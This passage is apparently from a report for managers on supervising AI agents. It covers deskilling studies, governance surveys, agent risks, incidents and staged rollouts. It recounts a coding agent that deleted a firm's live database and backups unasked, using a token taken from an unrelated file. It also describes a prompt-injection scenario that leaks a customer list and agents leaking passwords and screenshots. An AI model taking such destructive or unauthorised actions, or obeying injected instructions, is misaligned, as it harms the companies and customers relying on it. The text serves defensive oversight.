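The study closest to supervising an agent is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a gap that would put the average agent user around the 21st percentile of the chatbot group.

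Careful review may have helped a little. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. But the students who reviewed file by file knew more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

The effect also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which AI improved results on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while people had it. When they then worked without it, they did worse and gave up more often.

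In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults logic puzzles and deducted points from some of them for using AI hints. People improved less from the first to the last phase when hints carried a small penalty than when there were no hints, though the evidence was weak. Improvement was related to how long people worked on a puzzle alone, not to how many hints they requested. People also performed better with AI than they could without it, so a manager can't judge a reviewer's own ability from work done with the agent.

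In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Those who used the model performed better on average.

| Study | What it shares with supervising an agent | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Both colonoscopy studies | Professionals look for problems with a machine's help | The doctor does the work and the AI takes no action |
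| Shen and Tamkin | People have to find faults in code | A chat assistant, and a single session |
| Balepur and colleagues | An agent does the work and a person reviews it | Students, and a test of understanding instead of errors caught |
| Liu | People must think alone after relying on AI | Short exercises, with nothing to approve |
| Wu and colleagues | People can do the thinking or leave it to the AI | Puzzles, and hints that were always right |

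None of these studies followed people who supervised agents for months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. It adds that current data on AI adoption capture the use of existing skills much better than the formation of new ones, so a decline in learning could go unnoticed.

### Trials of training

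No published trial appears to have tested whether a course makes people better at supervising AI agents. The most similar trials involve chatbots, predictions and images, and their results are mixed.

The most worrying result comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed ones.

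That average includes three cases without errors, so the harm in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. The 20 hours of training did not prevent this harm, but because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all its participants were trained.

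In an earlier experiment, teaching people where a language model fails did not make them more accurate when they answered questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues found that such teaching did make people better at predicting when the model would be wrong. A reviewer who recognizes a doubtful answer may not be able to correct it, but recognizing it is often enough, because they can hold the payment and ask a specialist.

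Training in a narrow skill can also work. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a brief expert-led course helped analysts distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. Earlier courses had often made people suspicious of real images too, but these analysts got better at recognising them. Payment reviewers likewise need to spot incorrect requests without becoming suspicious of correct ones, since most requests are correct.

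There is less evidence that general AI literacy courses work. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees in a robotics programme improved on the quizzes after each unit, but their scores on two broader tests of AI literacy did not rise significantly. The study had few trainees, so it could have missed a modest benefit. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training. They rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, but a higher self-rating doesn't mean they would catch more mistakes.

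Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that the evidence for training educators comes largely from knowledge tests, interviews and self-reports. They followed 87 educators past the end of a course by analysing more than 17,000 messages with the chatbots the educators had built. They found, among other problems, that educators did not test their chatbots the way people later used them.

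*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 388 employees of Gap, a large clothing retailer. Some received standard instruction in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and others learned to treat it as a "thought partner". The second group produced more of the very best documents. In a separate task, the same group worked in pairs and had to talk a plan through, then let Copilot draft it from the transcript. They produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked as they liked. Many never managed to follow the procedure, and 77 people could not connect with their partners.

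These results are hard to interpret because one group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon. A language model graded the documents, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The experiment also measured how well people write with AI, which may have little to do with how well they check its work.

The evidence supports short, specific training on an agent's known errors more than long general courses. To test its own course, a company with 40 reviewers could train 20 chosen at random, then give all 40 the same test before training the rest. If the test contained ten errors, each group would produce 200 results. If the trained group caught 65% of the errors and the other group 50%, the difference would probably not be due to chance, unless reviewers differed greatly from one another.

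### Junior staff who no longer do the work

Experienced clerks can judge an agent's payments because they used to settle disputes themselves. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Junior staff today cannot be expected to have the clerks' skills either, because they have not settled disputes themselves.

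Junior staff also have fewer conversations in which to learn. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom found learning with AI faster but shallower. Twelve said they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and overall design.

Managers may not notice the problem. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as more knowledgeable students' code, but understood it less. Similarly, a junior clerk with an agent may resolve as many disputes correctly as a senior clerk, as long as the agent makes no mistakes.

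Early help from AI does not always harm beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked AI-assisted training to better quality in doctors' later colonoscopies. Their retrospective study covered only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. The trainees also still performed the examinations themselves, whereas a clerk whose agent handles disputes may never settle one.

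Firms have published little about what staff need to learn, and hardly any results from training. PwC's early training in supervision and scepticism prepares new auditors for the job they will have, but they can't learn what a normal set of accounts looks like from scepticism alone. Some of the junior developers set rules for themselves, and one won't use a function without understanding the reason for it. Such rules cost the employer nothing, but they are easy to drop when a deadline approaches.

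A company could instead let juniors do the work before they review it. A new clerk might settle 100 disputes by hand, then calculate the answer in another 100 before seeing the agent's, and then take the reviewers' test. If a dispute takes 30 minutes by hand and three minutes to review, the first 100 take 45 hours longer than reviewing them would, which costs €2,250 at €50 an hour. No trial has shown that 100 is the right number, so the company should use the test results to decide when a clerk is ready.

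## Risks left open when agents are deployed quickly

Even a well-trained reviewer can check only the requests that reach them. An agent that nobody registered may never send one, and an agent with too much access can do damage before a person sees anything. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many companies started using agents before they dealt with these problems.

### Four surveys on use and control

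Much of the evidence comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), EY's poll of technology companies (2026), IBM's study of technology executives (2026) and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). All four firms sell advice or software for managing AI, so they benefit when readers worry about their own controls.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Published wording | Result |
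|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries, August to September 2025 | "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?" | 23% at least moderately; 74% expected this within two years |
| Deloitte | The same people | "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents" | 21% have one |
| EY | 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, January to February 2026 | AI adoption is outpacing the "ability to effectively manage the business risks" | 78% |
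| IBM | 2,000 top technology executives in 33 countries and regions, January to April 2026 | "AI adoption is already outpacing current governance capabilities" | 77% |
| IBM | The same people | "fully ready for the scale of AI agent deployment" expected in the next year | 11% |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | No single question; McKinsey rates agent governance on four levels from the answers | About 30% at level 3 or higher |

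The wording in the table comes from the publishers' summaries, except for Deloitte's question about use. The exact questions matter because people tend to agree with statements put to them. If EY asked leaders whether they agreed that adoption was outpacing risk management, it probably got a higher figure than it would have by asking which of the two was ahead.

Deloitte contrasts the 21% of companies that had mature governance in 2025 with a forecast of 74% for agent use. Only 23% used agents at least moderately that year, so in principle nearly all of these users could have had mature governance. Deloitte does not report how far the two groups overlap. The forecast is worrying only if governance fails to grow along with use. Use has grown. In McKinsey's separate survey in mid-2026, 40% of large companies were scaling agents.

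EY's 78% figure applies to large American technology companies, which probably adopt AI faster than a maker of air filters does. It also refers to AI in general. The poll's main subject was "autonomous AI", which EY defines as systems that can perform any intellectual task at least as well as people. An agent that settles invoices doesn't need to meet that standard.

IBM's 11% includes only executives who feel completely prepared, so many of the other 89% may feel mostly prepared. McKinsey assigns the maturity levels itself, so companies don't apply their own definitions of "mature", but the levels still depend on what respondents choose to report.

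### What self-reported maturity can show

Self-reports are good evidence of what leaders worry about, but much weaker evidence that a control exists, and they can't show that it works. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* describes a survey of 1,878 IT and security staff, sponsored by the software company OpenText. In it, 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes to deal with data leaks and malicious instructions to AI, but only 35% of junior staff agreed. The executives may have been thinking of a policy that nobody applies, or the staff may not have known about controls that run in the background. A manager can find out which by asking to see a control's log.

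Written policies can also create a false impression of control. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* cites a study by an initiative of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The study found references to policies and committees more often than evidence of working controls. Only 12.4% of the companies reported even having a policy to ensure that a person oversees their AI systems.

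Companies disagree on what counts as an incident. IBM's respondents reported an average of 54 agent incidents in a year, while only about 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey reported any AI incident. IBM counted any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct, so an agent's wrong payment could count as an incident if a clerk had to fix it.

By that definition, 54 is almost certainly too low, evidently because companies leave most corrections out of the count. IBM's respondents expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than when they were surveyed, which implies they had about 1,200 at the time. IBM assumes that each agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. At only 100 a day, 1,200 agents would make about 44 million decisions a year, and 54 corrections would be one for roughly every 800,000 decisions. With a tenth as many agents, it would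 still be only one for every 80,000.

Respondents probably remember serious incidents more easily than others. They said that 17% of the 54 incidents a year, or about nine, took more than four hours to contain, and that 37% of these serious incidents exposed data or breached security.

### Six risks that companies often leave open

#### More access than the job needs

Agents often get more access than they need because the broadest permission is the quickest to set up. A developer who wants an agent to read one database may give the agent an administrator's login, and as long as the agent works, nobody has a reason to restrict its access later.

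The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, recommends separate permissions for reading and changing data, and for drafting and sending messages. Lee also notes that a login check confirms who is acting, but not whether the action is part of their job. If an accounts agent downloads the customer list, the system may record only a valid login.

#### Agents nobody has registered

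Staff can start agents without telling the IT department, and a pilot agent can keep running after its project ends, perhaps with the login of someone who has since changed jobs. Nobody reviews the work of these agents or updates their limits.

In IBM's survey, 70% of executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it. EY's respondents estimated that 52% of AI initiatives in individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. That figure is a guess, because leaders can't count projects they don't know about. One AI leader Deloitte interviewed discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running.

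#### Leaks of confidential data

An agent can leak data without any attacker if it reads more than it needs and then copies what it read to the wrong place. A thief can use a password copied into a log or report as easily as one in the original file. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead collected all the variables on the computer, leaking live passwords.

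Employees can cause leaks too. In EY's poll, 45% of technology executives said their company had confirmed or suspected a leak of sensitive data in the past year because staff used outside AI tools without permission. Tighter limits on the company's own agents would not have prevented those leaks, but giving staff an approved tool they liked might have.

#### Instructions hidden in outside content

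Agents read emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and an attacker can put instructions in that text. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models don't reliably distinguish material to read from commands to follow.

Lee gives the example of an agent that, while summarising a business partner's document, finds a hidden instruction to send the customer list to someone outside the company. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has one. Lee thinks that telling the agent to ignore outside instructions is not enough, and that the company should also restrict which data the agent can open and where it can send information, to limit the harm a deceived agent can do.

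#### A new model behind the same agent

A supplier may update the language model inside an agent, or the company may switch to a cheaper one. The agent keeps its name, login and limits, but it may make different mistakes. For example, if a contract is missing, the old model might have asked about it, while the new one might guess the price. The company's measured error rate, automatic checks and reviewer training were all based on the old model.

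IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) encourages companies to build systems that let them replace models quickly without rewriting workflows. This can save money and make a company less dependent on one supplier. But if a workflow stays the same when the model changes, people may assume they don't need to test it again.

The company can test the new model on old cases whose correct answers it knows. Suppose the new model makes a mistake in 2% of disputes that the old model handled correctly. A test with 50 independent cases has a 64% chance of including at least one such mistake (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), while a test with 200 has a 98% chance. Once the company has collected the cases, it can reuse them to test every later change.

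#### Nobody clearly responsible

The department that uses an agent, the IT team that connected it and the supplier that built it can each assume that someone else is checking it. Two-thirds of the executives in IBM's survey said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. In EY's poll, half said the people in charge of AI governance could independently halt an important project that failed safety standards. Another 42% said this required the board or the chief executive, and an agent can do a great deal of damage while a company waits for its board to meet.

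McKinsey gave organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI an average maturity score of 2.6 out of 4, compared with 1.8 for those without one. This doesn't prove that naming an owner improves controls, since well-run companies are more likely to have both an owner and good controls, but naming one takes little effort.

Lee explains that under South Korean data protection law, a company that hires an outside AI firm to process personal data must still supervise that firm. The contract should therefore specify how soon the firm reports an incident and which records it will hand over for an investigation.

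### PocketOS, April 2026

An AI agent used by PocketOS, a small car rental software firm, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. A large company could easily make the same mistakes. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and the firm's founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

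Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had credentials that did not match the test environment. It decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent then found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and, according to Crane, did not know it could also delete data.

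The agent sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the live database and its backups.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

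Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and had recovered the database by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and deletions through Railway's website already had a 48-hour grace period that direct requests from software did not.

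Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the option was not obvious when creating one. Either way, PocketOS had stored a token far more powerful than its staff realised.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This "confession" attracted attention, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question. It does show how little protection a written rule gives. The agent quoted an instruction not to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Those commands manage versions of code, so the rule, taken literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume.

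There were several chances to prevent the damage:

| Moment | What could have prevented the damage | Who or what would do it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS creates the token | A token that can change only web domains | A person, if the provider offers one |
| PocketOS stores the token | A password store that the agent cannot open | A technical limit |
| The credentials do not match | The agent stops and asks for help | The agent, which is unreliable |
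| The agent requests the deletion | Confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use | A person, supported by a technical limit |
| Railway receives the request | A delay before the deletion becomes final | A technical limit |
| The data disappear | A recent backup in a separate place, which staff have practised restoring | Both |

Requiring a person to confirm the deletion would have helped only if the confirmation prompt had been clear. The agent's request contained the command "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers, without the name of the database or a warning that customers depended on it. A hurried developer who thought the agent was working in the test environment might have approved it.

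Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions requested by software would now also wait 48 hours. The delay is a good remedy for an accidental deletion if someone notices within two days. It would not help if an agent used a token with broad permissions to copy customers' data, since nobody can undo a leak.

Railway also recommends connecting agents through its own interface, where users choose which projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab wrote that the interface's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use.

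### The theft at Binance and leaks from 343 technology firms

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had used one of the company's AI tools to prepare the theft, according to Reuters' summary of Binance's incident report in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026).

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops wallets for Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a software tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

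In September the attackers posed as recruiters and contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used the compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a script against the service that authorises transfers (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). In the first four minutes, they removed 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets.

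Neither news report explains what the AI tool did or which systems it could reach, so it is hard to judge how much it helped the attackers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal called the use of the victim's own AI the only new element. The other steps used familiar methods that didn't need AI, including exploiting an overly broad permission to deploy software. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious behaviour on video calls, but his assessment doesn't obviously favour that product. If he is right, tighter limits on the AI tool might only have forced the attackers to find another route.

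Binance also struggled to stop the theft after noticing it. Suspending withdrawals did not block every transfer, and staff had to develop new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations while money was still leaving. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By early November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied involvement. Segal's point about the fake interview is more useful to other companies. An employee who suspects a coding test was malicious has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it reveals that they were looking for another job. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

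In the second case, which involved no theft, AI coding agents placed more than 13,000 screenshots in public online repositories, according to *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, September 2026). The images exposed customer records and unreleased product features. A screenshot shows everything on the screen, and a program that searches text for passwords or customers' names can easily miss them in an image.

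### What a reviewer could have prevented

A reviewer could have helped most with the screenshots, because publishing a file is a separate step that a company can hold for approval, and a person who opens an image can often recognise a customer record. Checking 13,000 images at ten seconds each would take about 36 hours, an average of about six minutes for each of the 343 firms. But reviewers who see hundreds of harmless images will probably start to miss the harmful ones, so it is better to let agents publish only to private repositories and have a person approve the exceptions.

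At PocketOS, a reviewer could have intervened only if Railway's system had held the request, so the technical limit had to be in place before human review could work.

At Binance, approval by a second employee might have failed as well, because the attackers controlled the computers of two wallet developers. The approver would have needed separate hardware, since an approval sent from a compromised computer cannot be trusted. The company could also have capped hourly withdrawals from its wallets. With a cap of $100 million an hour, for example, the thieves could have taken at most about $400 million in four hours, if they could not change the cap. Such a cap would also delay some large withdrawals by customers.

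Protection against hidden instructions also depends mainly on technical limits. A reviewer can catch a strange outgoing email, but may be unable to notice an agent sending data through a web request that never appears on the approval screen. People are more useful after a change of model, because specialists can check a larger sample of the agent's work for a few weeks. Assigning responsibility is entirely a job for managers.

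IBM's researchers argue that control "can no longer hinge on human approval gates" when agents make thousands of decisions a day. IBM sells an automated alternative to those gates, but its researchers are right about routine decisions. Their argument is much weaker for rare actions such as deleting a production database, because a person has time to consider them properly if the system waits.

### A short audit for managers

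A manager can do this audit with help from one person in IT. It works best if they ask for records and demonstrations, because a policy document shows only what the company intended to do.

The first task is to find the agents. The manager should start by collecting active logins, access tokens and invoices from AI suppliers, because the company's register omits any agent that was never registered. The next step is to pick 30 agents at random from these records and look for each one in the register. If six are missing, roughly a fifth of the agents in these records are probably unregistered. If none are missing, the share could still be as high as about 10%.

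For each agent that can spend money, delete data or contact outsiders, the manager then asks for the following:

| Risk | Evidence to ask for | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Too much access | A list of everything the agent's login can do, exported from the system, and a log of what it did in the past 90 days | The login can delete data or change permissions, but the agent has never needed to |
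| Unregistered agents | The name of the agent and the person behind each active login or token | Nobody can explain what a login is for |
| Leaks | A log of the files the agent opened and every place it sent data | IT can't tell where the data went |
| Hidden instructions | A test in which a document contains a harmless instruction to send an invented file to a test address | The file arrives |
| Change of model | The date of every change, and results on the same saved cases before and after it | The supplier can change the model without telling the company |
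| Unclear responsibility | The names of the owner and a deputy, and the date they last practised stopping the agent | Two departments each name the other |

Two demonstrations are worth the extra time. In the first, IT restores yesterday's data from a backup that the agent's login can't reach. PocketOS learned only after the deletion that its newest usable backup was three months old. In the second, the owner revokes the agent's access in a test system while the manager times it, and then they check that every token the agent could use has stopped working. If revoking access takes half an hour, the company has to assume that a misbehaving agent will have that long to act, and set the agent's spending and deletion limits accordingly.

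Fierce Network quotes IBM's rule that an agent should not go into use unless it is "registered, owned, observable and stoppable". The manager can also apply this rule to agents already in use. An agent that fails any of these four conditions should lose its rights to pay, delete and send until someone fixes the problem, but it can usually keep reading the data it needs. In the dispute over the air filters, the agent could still compare the bill with the contract and draft the email, and a clerk would send the email and release the payment.

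## How fast to widen an agent's authority

Once the manufacturer has dealt with any problems its audit found, the head of accounts will want to know when the agent can release payments by itself. Widening an agent's authority saves reviewers' time but removes a check. Executives, consultants and software sellers disagree about how quickly companies should do it, and most of them have a commercial interest in their answer.

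### The case for speed

One argument for widening an agent's authority quickly is that competitors won't wait. Steve Chase leads AI work at KPMG, a consulting firm that earns money by helping companies scale. Commenting on the firm's survey for late 2025, he said that some organisations stall after early deployments while "the leaders are scaling fast and pulling ahead".

ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, also uses them in its own business. *How ElevenLabs' CTO is rolling out AI agents* (Kell, 2026) reports that one agent handled more than 3,000 sales enquiries in 2026 and assessed over 90% of them without a person's help. One customer completed a purchase while dealing only with two agents. Alex Holt, an ElevenLabs technology chief, expects larger gains within six months. But Holt says some results take a long time to appear, such as whether the company's recruiting agent helps it hire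 the right people.

People also learn from using agents. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, told CX Dive that even companies that test an agent thoroughly won't discover certain problems until customers use it. Two MIT professors, Kellogg and Ramakrishnan, warn in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* against waiting too long to look for new products and markets, although they would start with a few valuable workflows.

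Gartner (2026) warns that restricting simple agents too tightly slows a company's projects and encourages staff to build agents unofficially.

The last argument is about the time review takes. *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* (Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues) reports that 70% of the 130 chief information and technology officers surveyed by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman required human approval at each step. If an agent takes 40 steps to settle a dispute and each approval takes one minute, supervising it takes 40 minutes. If a clerk could settle the same dispute by hand in 30 minutes, the company would save time by not using the agent.

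### The case for caution

Alan Trefler, head of the software company Pegasystems, says in Computer Weekly's *Pegasystems CEO and founder Alan Trefler on AI agent ‘madness’* that running thousands of agents in a large company is "madness". He argues that agents are too unpredictable for important processes and may treat customers inconsistently or break a law by accident. Pegasystems sells an alternative, in which AI helps design a workflow that then runs the same way every time.

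Neil Ward-Dutton of the research firm IDC agrees with Trefler about high-volume critical work, such as checking eligibility for insurance payments. For less critical work, such as translating advertisements or checking that an online catalogue is up to date, Ward-Dutton thinks fleets of agents would be fine. This distinction is more useful than a general verdict on agents because a company can undo a bad translation much more easily than a wrongly refused claim.

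In *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik makes a narrower argument. He objects to "speed for its own sake" rather than to the use of AI, which he thinks nobody can stop. He fears that companies that change too quickly will lose safety checks and suffer long outages or lost data.

Controls are also harder to add later. Only 27% of the technology chiefs in Oliver Wyman's survey had bought or built a system for governing agents before they had their first agent, and 60% were adding one when many agents were already in use. Boileau and colleagues estimate that the difference between disciplined and rushed adoption could reach 10% to 15% of the relevant costs each year. They don't explain how they reached this estimate, and their firm sells advice on disciplined adoption.

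Finally, the returns are uncertain. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 37% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Supporters of caution can conclude that companies lose little by waiting, while supporters of speed can reply that profits are missing because companies hold their agents back. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) describes a circular problem in which companies unsure of the return keep agents in pilots, where large returns are unlikely to appear.

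### Evidence on the pace of rollouts

No study appears to have compared similar companies that widened their agents' authority at different speeds. The available evidence comes from surveys, company stories and one public pilot.

#### Rollbacks and cancelled projects

Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies about agents that communicate with customers. Of the organisations that had deployed such agents, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The most common cause was exposure of customers' data (31%), followed by invented answers or damage to the brand (22%).

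The rate was higher, at 81%, among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. This doesn't show that safeguards cause failures. Sinch suggests these organisations notice problems that others miss. They may also run more agents, or have built their safeguards after a failure. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes from the same data that customers need better infrastructure.

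A rollback can be a sign that a company is in control. Carlucci considers the high rollback rate almost a positive, because it shows that companies want to get their agents right. By that reasoning, the rate matters less than how much harm each agent did before somebody switched it off, which the survey's published findings don't include.

By contrast, a survey by another seller, the automation software company Jitterbit (2026), found that only 2.5% of organisations reported a failed project or a negative return. Both results can be true, since a company that withdraws an agent for a month and repairs it may not consider the project a failure. But managers can't use either survey to decide how fast to widen an agent's authority.

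In KPMG's survey, the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% at the start of the year to 42%, then fell to 26% in one quarter. KPMG says the drop does not match what it sees at leading companies. Companies may have withdrawn agents, or become stricter about what they call one. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will retire agents or reduce their autonomy because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident.

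#### Companies that reversed course

Quartz (2026) describes several companies that brought people back. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut more than 40 customer service jobs and introduced a voice bot. Calls increased instead of falling, and the bank reversed the cuts. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with quality problems that its automated systems had missed, and its chief executive says this saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

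These cases concern replacing staff, which is a different decision from letting an agent act without approval. They are also a biased sample, because companies whose cuts went smoothly have no reversal to report. Still, the bank's experience is a good reason to widen an agent's authority in steps. If the bot had first answered a tenth of the calls, the bank would probably have noticed the problem before cutting the jobs.

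A widely reported reversal at Amazon is less certain. Rogelberg cites a Financial Times report that, after several outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied having such a requirement. It said only one of the incidents it discussed was related to AI and none involved code written by AI.

#### Companies that report large gains

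Tinkoff and colleagues classify a small group of 92 respondents as "high performers" because they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its impact significant. These respondents were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. They were also more likely to have determined when a person needs to check the output. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others.

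The companies that report the largest gains combine wide use with clear rules about review. This is only a correlation. Well-run companies may be better at both, and the respondents themselves estimated how much profit came from AI. But it is some evidence against the idea that a company must choose between using agents widely and supervising them.

#### A staged rollout in Utah

In January 2026 the US state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to Healthesystems, doctors review the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune (2026) describes later checks on 10% of cases, and says the first stage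 covers 250 renewals for each category of medication, not 250 patients in total.

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agent passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. The sample was small, and the figures come from Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review.

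Doctors therefore disagreed with about one recommendation in 11. Some of these disagreements may have been about harmless matters, but without the first stage the renewals would have gone to pharmacies before any doctor saw them. The pilot shows that a staged rollout can produce figures on which a company and the public can base the next decision, though it can't show whether a faster rollout would have hurt anyone.

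### Four stages

Most arguments for moving quickly are reasons to let many people use agents soon, and few require agents to act alone. Staff can learn from an agent that only makes proposals, and having an approved one gives them less reason to build their own. Only the time that review takes is a reason to widen the agent's authority. A company can therefore introduce proposal-only agents quickly and remove approval requirements slowly, one type of action at a time.

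Forrester likewise advises companies to start with limited tasks, approval gates and a way to roll back, and to widen autonomy only when the controls justify it. The manufacturer in the filter dispute could use these stages for payments of up to €800:

| Stage | How a payment happens | Conditions for moving up | What moves the agent back | Who approves the move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposes only | The agent calculates the sum; a clerk enters the payment | Specialists agree with at least 100 proposals; the checkpoint works in a test system; reviewers pass their test | Repeated errors of one kind: the company withdraws the agent | Head of accounts |
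| 2. Acts with approval | The agent prepares the payment; a clerk releases it | The failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence; the record includes a month-end; staff have practised stopping a payment | Reviewers catch too few seeded errors | Head of accounts and head of internal control |
| 3. Acts with monitoring | The payment waits for an hour while a program checks it and a clerk can stop it | New payments support the same 1% limit; the program catches seeded errors | A wrong payment gets past the check | Head of accounts and head of internal control |
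| 4. Acts with sampling | The agent pays at once; a clerk later checks 10% of payments | None; this is the last stage | The sample no longer supports the 1% limit, or a complaint reveals a new kind of error | Not applicable |

At stage 1 the agent needs only read access. That protects the company's systems, but Gartner points out that people may trust bad advice and carry it out themselves. The specialists should therefore calculate the sum before they see the agent's answer.

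Gartner recommends stronger controls as autonomy increases. For agents that act alone, these include continuous monitoring, quick ways to undo actions, and "circuit breakers", which halt an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. For example, the payment system could stop an agent that pays out more than €20,000 in an hour. The company should build and test these controls before the agent reaches stage 3, to avoid having to add them later, the problem that Boileau and colleagues describe.

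Not every action should go through all the stages. The manufacturer might keep submissions to a regulator at stage 2 permanently, because nobody can take them back.

#### Who decides

The head of accounts and the head of internal control should both approve any move to a higher stage. The head of accounts benefits from faster payments and may judge the evidence generously, while the head of internal control has no such incentive. Any single reviewer should be able to return the agent to stage 2 at once, and the two managers can then decide whether to restore its authority. If an agent uses a login or tool unrelated to its task, the reviewer should suspend it completely.

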